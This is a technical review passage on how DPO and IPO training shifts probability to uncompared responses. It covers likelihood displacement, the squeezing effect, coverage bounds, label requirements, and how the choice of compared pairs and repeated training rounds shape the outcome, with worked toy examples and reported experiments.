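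Signals that are easier to measure can supplement such evaluations. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) identifies two signs that DPO or IPO has begun to harm performance. The model's choice among its most likely next tokens becomes less varied, and the total probability of those tokens shrinks. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations and found that some overfitted or lost earlier skills. The best indicator in that comparison was whether the chosen responses had become more likely than under the reference model, which a large margin between chosen and rejected responses did not guarantee.

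## Where the probability goes when most responses never appear in the data

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the model only through the ratio of the probabilities it gives the two compared responses, so a wide margin doesn't determine how much probability the pair keeps or which other responses get the rest.

### Minimisers that favour a response nobody compared

Fisch and colleagues proved that when no two pairs share a response, minimising the DPO loss makes every margin infinite. They also showed that, with a separate parameter for each response, a policy minimises the loss exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a probability above zero, however small.

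Suppose response a was preferred to response b, nobody has compared response c with anything, the reference model is uniform and β is 1. A policy that assigns 99% probability to a and 1% to b has a loss of 0.01. A policy that assigns 1% to a, 0.0001% to b and the remaining 99% to c nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged, yet its loss is 0.0001, because its odds of a against b are 10,000 to 1 instead of 99 to 1.

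Gradient descent on this toy policy does not find that minimum. Since the parameter of c stays fixed, a policy that starts out uniform assigns 99.3% probability to a by the time the margin reaches 10. In a language model, however, the compared responses start out very unlikely. If each token has a probability of about 32%, a response of 100 tokens has a probability of about 10^−50. A margin of 10 multiplies the probability of a by about 148, and the model still never writes it. If each response had its own parameter, training would make no visible difference. The model's visible behaviour therefore depends on how training on a and b changes other responses through shared parameters.

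### How a preferred response loses probability

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate the effect of one small gradient step. Let g(y) be the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the model's parameters, which is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest. A DPO step moves the parameters along g(y_w) − g(y_l), so the log-probability of any response y changes by approximately

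w · g(y) · (g(y_w) − g(y_l)),

where w is the learning rate times βσ(−βh) and is always positive. For the preferred response itself, the change is proportional to |g(y_w)|² − g(y_w) · g(y_l). This is negative if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has a sufficiently longer one. The log-probability of the rejected response then falls even further, so the loss still improves.

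Fisch and colleagues show where this can lead in a bag-of-words model, which draws every word of a response independently from one shared distribution. Suppose the vocabulary has four words (the, cat, sat, ran) and "the cat sat" is labelled as preferred to "the cat ran". "The" and "cat" appear in both sentences, so their effects cancel, and training can only make "sat" more likely and "ran" less likely, at every position. The table gives the probability of three sentences as the margin grows, starting from a uniform distribution.

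| Margin | the cat sat | the cat ran | sat sat sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1.4 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.003% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.004% | under 0.000001% | 96% |

The preferred sentence's probability rises a little at first, then collapses as probability moves to a sentence that isn't in the data. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises during training, and that probability moves to strings repeating the word whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected one.

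The damage depends on how much the two responses overlap. If the rejected sentence were "a dog ran", all three preferred words would gain equally, and the probability of "the cat sat" would rise from 0.5% (with a six-word vocabulary) towards 3.7%. Early stopping has to compromise, because a run short enough to protect similar pairs will underfit distinct ones. Unlike the model in this example, real language models take word order into account, so the example shows how the damage can occur but gives little indication of how large it would be.

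### Yan and colleagues' toy network

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, looked for the same collapse in a small neural network and then in two language models. They start from the slopes of the DPO loss. With π₊ and π₋ for the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses,

(∂L/∂π₋) / (∂L/∂π₊) = −π₊/π₋.

If the preferred response has a probability of 50% and the rejected one 0.5%, the DPO loss is a hundred times as steep in the rejected response's probability as in the preferred one's. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero with β below 1, the slope in that probability grows without limit, while the slope in the preferred response's probability vanishes. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO degenerates into suppressing rejected responses. The preferred response often shares tokens with the rejected one, so its probability falls too, and the lost probability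 spreads over responses outside the dataset.

The ratio is correct but explains less than this. A network's parameters act on log-probabilities, and the DPO loss has a slope of the same size, βσ(−βh), in the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses. An appendix to the paper similarly finds that, for single tokens, both responses produce gradients of the same scale. The imbalance therefore cannot by itself lower the preferred response's probability, so the drop must come from the overlap between the responses.

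The toy experiment by Yan and colleagues has four prompts, each with one optimal response, and ten possible responses. Four of the responses are preferred, four are rejected, and two never appear in the data. The policy is a three-layer network that maps a prompt to a probability distribution over the ten responses. They set a response's starting probability to 0.12 to imitate on-policy data, which the trained model generates itself, and to 0.02 to imitate off-policy data, which comes from another source.

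When the preferred and rejected responses both started at a probability of 0.12, the preferred ones first gained probability and later lost it. The rejected ones fell by dozens of orders of magnitude, and the two unseen responses gained. If each prompt and response had its own parameter, the optimal response could never lose probability, because every label would raise its parameter and lower another. The decline in the preferred responses must therefore come from the network's shared parameters.

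Yan and colleagues compared four scenarios, with the preferred and rejected responses each either on-policy or off-policy. Dispersion was mildest when both were on-policy, where the optimal response peaked at a probability of about 0.6. They attribute this to the rejected response's higher starting probability, which means it takes longer to reach the range where its slope explodes. The starting probabilities also determine how much is left for unseen responses. Eight responses at 0.12 each leave 4% for the two unseen ones, but eight at 0.02 leave 84%, so in the fully off-policy scenario most of the probability is on unseen responses before training begins.

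Yan and colleagues present the toy setup as an exaggeration. It repeats the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, while real DPO training usually makes one pass through the data. They suggest reading each toy response as a token, since a token can recur many times in one pass and can appear in both responses of a pair.

### The four scenarios on Baichuan2

Yan and colleagues repeated the four scenarios with Baichuan2 models of 13 and 33 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems. The 33B model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst as the on-policy preferred and rejected responses. The off-policy preferred responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the rejected ones came from a weaker 7B Qwen model. GPT-4 then graded the trained models on problems from MATH and from a second test, SuperCLUE-Math, which supplied no training data. The table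 shows the share of answers that got full marks.

| Training pairs | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 6.0% | 46.3% | 25.7% | 79.5% |
| Both on-policy | 7.9% | 52.8% | 29.9% | 80.2% |
| Preferred off-policy, rejected on-policy | 4.8% | 47.9% | 29.2% | 72.2% |
| Preferred on-policy, rejected off-policy | 4.3% | 41.2% | 28.2% | 74.8% |
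| Both off-policy | 3.2% | 39.5% | 28.6% | 80.2% |

(The paper also gives averages over the two tests, but those for the 13B model match the separate scores only if the two tests swap weights.)

On-policy pairs did best for both models, as the toy example suggests. The 13B results also fit the rest of the argument, since the two lowest-scoring runs were those whose rejected responses started out unlikely. The 33B results do not, because the fully off-policy run equalled the on-policy run on SuperCLUE and beat both mixed runs there by more than five points. When incomplete working is not penalised, the fully off-policy run also produced the most correct final answers on MATH, 38.1% against 37.5% for on-policy pairs.

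The 13B model was too weak to write enough good solutions, so its "on-policy" pairs came from the 33B model. Yan and colleagues argue that the two models' outputs have nearly the same distribution because they share training data. But the average log-probability per token of these responses was −0.92 under the 13B model and −0.36 under the 33B model, so they were much less likely under the smaller model.

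The log-probabilities before and after training test the mechanism more directly. The next table gives the change per token.

| Training pairs | 13B, preferred | 13B, rejected | 33B, preferred | 33B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on-policy | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Preferred off-policy, rejected on-policy | +0.05 | −0.31 | +0.16 | −0.07 |
| Preferred on-policy, rejected off-policy | +0.07 | −0.17 | +0.002 | −0.31 |
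| Both off-policy | +0.09 | −0.12 | +0.06 | −0.08 |

Preferred responses lost probability only in the on-policy runs, which scored best. They gained probability in the other three scenarios, so those runs did not show the late phase of the toy setup, in which preferred and rejected responses fall together. Yan and colleagues emphasise that rejected responses fell most slowly in the on-policy runs, which they regard as the key to avoiding damage. The slowest fall did go with the best scores, but the other runs did not follow this pattern. On the 13B model, the fully off-policy run had the next slowest fall and the lowest scores.

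Small changes in log-probability per token add up over a response. A drop of 0.05 per token makes a 200-token solution about 22,000 times less likely. The on-policy 13B model improved anyway, presumably because other correct solutions became more likely.

Yan and colleagues also trained a reward model and a DPO model from Baichuan2-33B on the same preference data. The reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response in held-out pairs rose steadily. The DPO model's accuracy fluctuated, and its progress slowed sharply in a second pass through the data. In separate tests on writing poems and slogans to strict formats, reinforcement learning with a reward model beat DPO on six of seven measures. For example, 82% of its poems followed the required tone pattern, compared with 75% for DPO.

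The paper attributes this advantage to the gradients, because the reward-model loss is equally steep in the two rewards. But the DPO loss is also equally steep in the rewards that its policy implies, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The difference is in the effect of shared parameters on unseen responses. If they cause a DPO policy to score an unseen response too highly, the policy becomes more likely to generate that response, whereas the same error in a reward model has no effect on generation until a policy is trained against it.

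### Similar pairs and likelihood displacement

An explanation based on similarity between responses fits the on-policy runs, where preferred responses lost probability. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

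Their simplest experiment rules out several earlier explanations, such as too small a model or too many competing examples. Each run trained a language model with DPO on one prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and one pair of one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, though much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". These figures are averages over ten prompts.

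To compute probabilities, a language model turns the prompt into a vector and takes its inner product with each token's own vector, which gives that token's logit. Training on one pair moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Any third token's logit rises in proportion to how well its vector aligns with that difference.

A one-dimensional example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it answer "Yes". The token vectors are fixed at +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives +1, so training raises the prompt's value. If that value starts at 0, each answer has a probability of 33%. When it reaches 2, the probabilities are 98% for "Yes", 1.8% for "No" and 0.2% for "Never". The model has learned the label, since it now favours "No" over "Never"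 by more than seven to one.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the vectors the network computes at each position. They sum these vectors over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. The score has the same form as the condition for a single gradient step, and a high score predicts that the preferred response will lose probability.

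They tested the score by training on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. On every model, the preferred responses lost more log-probability in subsets with higher scores, and they gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring subset. The number of differences between the two responses in a pair did not predict the losses. Length was also a factor, as the rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs.

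Displacement can make models less safe even when they are trained to refuse unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues trained two models to do this, using pairs of responses that each model had generated. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of pairs, and training moved probability from refusals to answers that complied. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term to the loss was less effective.

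On-policy data were therefore the safest choice in Yan and colleagues' experiments but harmful in Razin and colleagues'. Two responses sampled from the same model tend to be similar. On a mathematics problem, one may still be right and the other wrong, so training can make correct solutions more likely. When both are refusals, the preference label gives almost no information about whether to refuse. Razin and colleagues do not claim that such failures are universal, and they note that DPO has often improved general instruction-following, where displacement may be mostly benign.

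### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different account of where the probability goes. Lowering one token's log-probability raises the logit of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability, so likely tokens become more probable relative to unlikely ones. They call this the squeezing effect.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last one. The new probabilities are 80%, 14%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The rejected token lost less than one percentage point, but the top token gained ten, mostly from the two middle tokens, which no label had rejected. The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely, as it often is in off-policy data.

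Razin and colleagues object that this cannot explain displacement on its own. If the prompt's vector is fixed and each response is one token, the upward push on the preferred token exactly cancels the squeeze on the others. In the example, preferring the second token to the fourth with the same step size gives the four tokens probabilities of 52%, 41%, 6.7% and 0.3%, which doubles the preferred token's probability. They prove that the preferred token's probability can never fall in this setting. For longer responses the cancellation is incomplete, because the network conditions on different preceding text once the two responses diverge.

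Ren and Sutherland's main evidence comes from Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 preference pairs. They tracked many kinds of response, including paraphrases of both members of each pair, and nearly all became less likely under DPO. To find where the probability went, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next token at each position of the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. These tokens need not form a coherent answer, and Ren and Sutherland link their rising probability to the repetitive text that preference-trained models sometimes produce.

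They also tested a remedy that follows from the theory. Supervised training on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO makes the rejected ones more likely, which should weaken the squeeze. This training slowed the fall in other responses' probability. After four epochs of DPO, a ChatGPT judge preferred the resulting model to the standard one 69% of the time, and a Claude judge preferred it 60% of the time.

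Jian and colleagues likewise predict from theory that lost probability will move to the model's most likely output. They tested this on a single question, "11 × 12 = ?", with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They compared five correct responses with five incorrect ones and left the model's top response out of the data. DPO made the correct responses and the top response more likely, and the incorrect responses less likely. Squeezing would produce this result, but the result is not displacement, because the preferred responses also became more likely.

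Squeezing alone does not explain the results of Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments. The preferred token was already the most likely one, with an average starting probability between 0.65 and 0.99, so squeezing should have raised its probability. Instead, it lost probability to tokens that started out far less likely. Squeezing and shared representations probably both operate, with squeezing more important for unlikely off-policy responses and shared representations more important for pairs of similar responses.

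Later work has mostly refined the squeezing account. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO sharply lowers the likelihood of both preferred and rejected responses on held-out prompts too. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. Their loss is small, but DPO's weighting does not shrink their gradient enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also attributes squeezing to the downward push on rejected responses, and shows that the resulting errors grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

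Removing the downward push altogether would probably be a mistake. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's gradient into its upward and downward parts and measures whether each moves the model towards its state at the end of training. On prompts unlike the training data, the downward part worked against the upward part at first but contributed later. The paper suggests this may be why DPO generalises better than supervised training on the preferred responses alone.

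### Does IPO escape?

Like DPO, IPO does not determine how much probability uncompared responses receive. In the example with a, b and c, a policy that gives c 99.9% and splits the rest between a and b at odds of 1.05 to 1 minimises the IPO loss at β = 10. Bounding the margin therefore does not bound the policy's distance from the reference model.

Even among responses that do appear in the data, IPO treats an uncompared pair oddly. If a has beaten b and b has beaten c, IPO sets the margin of a over c to 1/β. Fisch and colleagues point out that adding a label in which a beats c shrinks this margin, though it should strengthen the case for a. With all three labels, the margin is 2/(3β).

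IPO's advantage over DPO is that it stops at a margin of 1/(2β), while DPO keeps increasing the margin. Until then, on a single pair and with very small steps, both take the model through the same sequence of policies, because every loss that depends only on the margin has a gradient along g(y_w) − g(y_l). In the bag-of-words example, IPO at β = 1 stops at a margin of 0.5, where the preferred sentence, "the cat sat", has risen from 1.6% to 1.9%. At β = 0.1 it stops at a margin of 5, where the preferred sentence is down to 0.4% and "sat sat sat" has 62%. Below a β of about 0.17, IPO leaves the preferred sentence less likely than it was before training.

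Experiments on language models also show that IPO is not immune. Razin and colleagues found similar displacement when they replaced DPO with IPO in the one-token experiments, and their similarity score predicted it as well as it had for DPO. In Yan and colleagues' mathematics tests on the 33B model, IPO solved 30.0% of the MATH problems and DPO solved 29.9%. IPO's cap probably had no effect there, because the margins were too small to reach it. With on-policy pairs, one pass of DPO widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses by about 0.001 per token, or 0.3 over a 300-token solution, while IPO's target at the paper's setting was a margin of 5.

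## How many comparisons are needed, and of which pairs

The DPO and IPO losses leave the probability of uncompared responses undetermined, so more labels on the same pairs would not determine what the model writes. Statistical guarantees for these losses therefore depend on which responses the dataset contains as well as on the number of labels.

### Coverage of one policy and of every policy

Suppose the reference model wrote the compared responses. The coverage coefficient of a policy π, also called its concentrability, is then

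C(π) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

averaged over responses drawn from π. It is 1 for the reference model itself, and 2 for a policy that always gives a response to which the reference model assigns 50%. For a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million response it is a million, and a developer would have to sample about a million responses to see that one once.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of guarantee in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. Under single-policy concentrability, the number of labels needed to match a good policy grows with that policy's own coefficient, whereas under all-policy concentrability it grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the model could represent. The gap between these coefficients is very large for language models. An ordinary good policy may have a small coefficient, but a fully flexible model could put all its probability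 on a 100-token response with a reference probability of 10^−50, which would give that policy a coefficient of 10^50.

DPO's guarantees are of the all-policy kind. An example from Huang and colleagues shows the problem, here with 100 labelled pairs. The reference model gives 50% to a safe response with a reward of 0.5, 49% to a poor response with a reward of 0, and 0.5% to each of two rare responses. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the developer knows everything except which is which. In 13% of datasets neither rare response appears. The labels then fit both possibilities equally well, and DPO may settle on the wrong one, with these results:

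| β | Safe response | Worthless rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 62% | 1% | 0.31 |

A policy that always gave the safe response would score 0.5, and its coefficient is only 2, so the data cover it well. But at β = 0.1 DPO does worse than the untrained model, because it gives 60% probability to a worthless response that nobody compared. A larger β limits this damage but leaves more probability on the poor response (37% at β = 1). A β of about 0.2 is a tolerable compromise in this small example. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can fail at every β. Their method obtains a single-policy guarantee by adding a chi-squared penalty, which penalises large increases in a rare response's probability more heavily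 than KL does.

That failure depends on a policy restricted to two possible sets of rewards. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and IPO have a different weakness when the policy has a free parameter for each response. For example, there might be three responses, the third of which the reference model never writes. If the policy's implied rewards for the first two, β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), are both 0.1 too low, the margin between them is still correct. But at β = 0.1, each has only 37% of its optimal probability. The other 63% of the total probability goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite.

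The two-step method can work with less coverage if the reward model's outputs are bounded. If they lie between −1 and 1, reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 can multiply a response's probability by at most e^20, or about 500 million, so a response that starts with probability 10^−50 remains practically impossible. Song and colleagues prove that, with bounded outputs, covering the policies within a certain KL distance of the reference model is enough. They conjecture that covering a single good policy would not be enough, since a policy can have a modest KL divergence and still raise some responses' probabilities enormously.

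Their experiments fit this explanation. They added a KL penalty to DPO, computed on unlabelled summaries that the model wrote during training. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1, and the win rate according to GPT-4 rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Both runs used the same preference labels, so the improvement came from controlling responses outside the dataset.

### Learning the direction of a preference and learning its size

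Even for a pair that the dataset covers, the number of labels needed depends on what the developer wants to learn. For a single pair, the middle column of the next table gives the number of labels needed for a 95% chance that the majority favours the better response. The last column gives the approximate number needed for a standard error of 0.25 in the estimated reward gap.

| Share preferring the better response | Labels to learn the direction | Labels to learn the size |
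|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 65 | 67 |
| 0.8 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1,600 |

When one response is almost always preferred to another, it is easiest to tell which one is preferred but hardest to estimate how strongly. This explains why some theoretical results on noisy labels are reassuring and others are alarming.

Im and Li's guarantee covers only direction. When a share ε of labels is flipped at random, the number of labels needed in their model grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², apart from logarithmic factors. That is 2.8 times as many labels as with clean data when 20% are flipped, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. In the table, the requirement likewise rises about ninefold when the preference falls from 80% to 60%.

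The requirement also depends on how well the model's internal representations separate prompts that call for opposite answers. Im and Li measured this separation on statements about wanting to remove safety precautions. It was 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. The models with greater separation were more robust to flipped labels, so a noisy dataset that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for another.

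Guarantees about the trained policy's reward also require knowing the size of preferences, which can take very many labels. Huang and colleagues' error bound contains the factor exp(2R), where R is the largest possible reward gap, so the number of labels needed for a given accuracy contains exp(4R). This factor is 256 if the best response beats the worst 80% of the time, and 96 million if it wins 99% of the time. This is a worst-case upper bound and surely too pessimistic for most data. The number of labels needed to measure a large gap on a single pair grows only as exp(R).

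The factor arises because the logistic function is nearly flat for large reward gaps, so very different rewards produce almost the same preference probability. Suppose two good responses have rewards of 6 and 5 and a bad one has a reward of 0. The good responses beat the bad one 99.75% and 99.33% of the time. Separating these rates by two standard errors takes about 4,100 labels in total. Comparing the two good responses directly takes about 15 labels, because people prefer the better one 73% of the time.

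The exponential factor can be avoided when the developer can choose the pairs, although Huang and colleagues call it an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, prove that the number of labels needed by one online method grows only polynomially with R. The method compares the current model's responses with those of a second policy, which it periodically replaces with the improved one so that the opponents stay strong enough for the labels to be informative. It also adds a bonus for responses that might beat those opponents. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a line of later work also optimises preferences rather than rewards. Sampling from the current model without a bonus is simpler, but the Bradley–Terry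 bound in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) still has an exponential factor.

### Errors that more labels cannot remove

All these bounds assume that the preferences fit Bradley–Terry. Wills and colleagues drop that assumption and bound DPO's excess loss, which is the gap between its population loss and the lowest that any predictor of preferences could reach. Their bound has separate parts for the errors due to misfit to Bradley–Terry, a limited network and finite data.

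The triangle-curl measures how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. For three independently drawn responses A, B and C, the log-odds that A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A are added, and the sum is squared. The triangle-curl is the average of this square, and it is zero exactly when Bradley–Terry holds.

In a cycle where 80% prefer a to b, 80% prefer b to c and 80% prefer c to a, each log-odds is 1.39, so the sum around the triangle is 4.16 and its square is 17.3. If the dataset draws the three responses equally often, three random draws are all different with probability 2/9. Otherwise the sum is zero, so the triangle-curl is 17.3 × 2/9 = 3.84.

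Wills and colleagues prove that, with a flexible enough network, the excess loss is at most the triangle-curl divided by 24, which is 0.160 for the cycle. If all true and predicted preference probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, it is also at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, or about 0.026 for δ = 0.2. The best scores for the cycle are all equal and predict an even split on every pair, so the exact excess loss is 0.128, much closer to the upper bound than to the lower. For the clear ranking in which 80% prefer a to b, b to c and a to c, the triangle-curl is 0.43, a ninth of its value for the cycle.

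Of the other two parts, the capacity error shrinks with a larger network and the finite-data error shrinks with more data, but at very different rates. With 1,000 input dimensions, doubling both the depth and the width lowers the bound on the capacity error by only about half a per cent, even for the smoothest scores the theorem covers. For scores clipped to between −2.3 and 2.3, which allows preference probabilities of up to 99%, one term of the finite-data bound falls from 0.13 with 10,000 labels to 0.013 with a million. Another term measures how easily the network can fit random labels, so it can increase with a larger network.

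A developer could in principle use this split to decide whether to buy more labels or change the preference model. But estimating the triangle-curl requires several labels on all three pairs among three responses to the same prompt, which most datasets lack. Wills and colleagues leave the design of an estimator to future work and exclude unanimous preferences.

### How the shape of the loss affects the guarantee

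When the loss is nearly flat, margins can be inaccurate even if the excess loss is small. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) bounds this inaccuracy for a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. If the excess loss is ε and the curvature of the loss is at least c, the average squared error in the margins is at most 2ε/c. A coverage constant then converts this bound on the dataset's responses into one on the ideal policy's responses, which is weaker when coverage is poor.

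The squared loss has the same curvature at every margin, whereas the logistic loss has curvature β²q(1 − q), where q is the predicted preference probability. At q = 99%, this is about a twenty-fifth of its value at 50%. As DPO's margins grow, the same excess loss therefore allows larger errors in the margin.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on summarisation with a T5 model of 770 million parameters, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra to judge the summaries. The logistic loss (DPO) and the squared loss (IPO) improved the model at a similar rate at first. DPO reached its best result after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO stayed near its peak. By the end of training the average margin was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The curvature of the loss with respect to β times the margin was 0.00066 for DPO and 2 for IPO.

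The comparison used β = 0.1 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO, which favours IPO's stability. But Agarwal and colleagues also tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for each loss. DPO did best at 0.1, and IPO's results barely changed across the three, so the difference in β is unlikely to explain the whole result.

IPO's better curvature comes with a less plausible assumption about preferences. The theory requires a single policy that is optimal on every pair, which for the squared loss means preference probabilities must be linear in reward gaps. If 80% prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, linearity would require 110% to prefer a to c. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the Bradley–Terry model is more realistic and extend their result to cases where their assumption holds only approximately.

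### Which pairs to compare

When no policy is optimal on every pair, the choice of pairs affects the answer even if the preferences are known exactly. Suppose 60% prefer a to b, 55% prefer a to c and 95% prefer b to c. A majority prefers a to each alternative, so a is the Condorcet winner. But if the dataset draws the three responses equally often, IPO ranks b first, because the average win rates are 55% for a, 62% for b and 33% for c (counting each response's win rate against itself as 50%). Response b has the highest average because it beats c much more often than a does.

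IPO ranks a first only if c makes up less than a fifth of the compared responses. At β = 0.1, IPO favours b over a by about 2 to 1 when all three responses are sampled equally often. It favours a over b by 1.6 to 1 when a makes up 80% of the draws and b and c make up 10% each. DPO ranks the responses in the same order as IPO in both cases because both responses in a pair come from the same distribution.

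In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen and colleagues prove that for any preferences with a Condorcet winner, some sampling distribution makes IPO rank that winner first, but no single distribution does so for all such preferences. Their proof uses distributions that favour the better responses, so a good model's own responses may be a sensible source of pairs. They also construct preferences with a consistent ranking for which the choice of distribution can move the best response to any position except last.

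IPO ranks the responses correctly under any sampling distribution if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that when a ranks above b and b above c, the preference for a over c is at least as strong as each of the other two. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this condition. The sampling distribution still affects the size of IPO's margins.

Sampling also determines which responses' probabilities change fastest in training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* analyses a single DPO gradient step. If each response has its own parameter, the step raises a response's probability when its actual win rate exceeds the model's prediction. The size of the change is proportional to that difference and to how often the response appears in the data. The probability of a good response therefore rises slowly if the response is rare in the dataset.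 The paper recommends training in rounds, with new responses sampled from each improved model.

### Repeated rounds on the model's own responses

New responses improve coverage where the current model needs it, but they also create a feedback loop. Chen and colleagues model this loop with two settings. The first, α, controls how far the reference model follows the latest policy: at 0 it stays fixed, and at 1 each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model. The other, λ, is the share of compared responses that come from the latest policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. Under IPO, each round produces

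π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the win rate of y against that mixture of responses.

With a preference cycle, the policy may never settle. For a symmetric three-way cycle in which each winner has 80% support, the general conditions that Chen and colleagues derive give the following thresholds when all compared responses come from the latest policy (λ = 1):

| α | Keeps oscillating if β is below | Settles from any start if β is above |
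|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 2.6 |
| 1 | any value | no guarantee |

Between the two thresholds, a policy that starts near uniform returns to uniform, but the theorem does not guarantee this for other starting points. Taking half the responses from a fixed source halves every threshold. A fixed source cannot help at α = 1, where the policy keeps shifting towards whichever response beats its current most likely one.

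Strongly transitive preferences cause the opposite problem, in which the policy settles on too few responses. In the simplest case, there are two responses, 80% of people prefer a, and the original reference model is uniform. Each round multiplies the old margin by α and adds 0.3/β. With α = 1, the margin after T rounds is 0.3T/β, so the probability of a approaches 100%, and β affects only how many rounds this takes. The same would happen if only 51% of people preferred a. With the 80% preference and β = 1, the probability of a is 57% after one round and 95% after ten. With β = 0.1, it is 95% after one round and 99.99% after three.

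With α below 1, the margin settles at 0.3/(β(1 − α)). Repeated rounds at β = 1 and α = 0.9 therefore end where a single round at β = 0.1 would. Updating the reference model between rounds effectively lowers the regularisation strength, even though β stays the same. Chen and colleagues generalise this result to any number of strongly transitive responses. They prove that all the probability ends on the best response when α = 1, and that when α is below 1 the policy becomes more concentrated as λ/(β(1 − α)) grows. They find the same two kinds of behaviour under DPO.

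They also ran the IPO update for 3,000 rounds on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Of the tables they kept, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 were strongly transitive. Raising α or λ/β strengthened the oscillations in the tables with cycles and the concentration in the strongly transitive ones. Cycles were rare even though each pair was compared on a randomly chosen quality, which encourages them. Concentration therefore seems the more likely danger for most prompts. The experiment applied the update to four responses at a time and did not train a language model.

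### Assumptions that real training breaks

The bounds describe how errors grow or shrink, but a developer cannot use them to work out how many labels are needed. The bound from Huang and colleagues contains the square root of log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent and n is the number of labels. For 8 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, log|Π| is about 9 × 10^10. With 100,000 labels, the square root is about 940 on a scale where rewards differ by 1, even before multiplying by the coverage and exponential factors. Trained models have far smaller errors than this, presumably because fine-tuning reaches only a tiny fraction of those policies.

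Most of the theory, including the derivation of IPO, assumes that both responses in a pair are sampled independently from one distribution, often the reference model. Datasets that keep only the best and worst of several samples break this assumption. Coverage calculated from the reference model's probabilities can then be badly wrong, because the dataset may omit responses that the model often generates.

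Another common assumption is that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Im and Li's guarantee doesn't need this assumption, but it covers only single-token responses and a number of training steps that shrinks in proportion to 1/β². Song and colleagues point out that treating DPO as equivalent to the two-step method requires an even stronger assumption, that the implied reward is accurate for every response, whereas fitting to data can at best make it accurate on average over the responses in the data.

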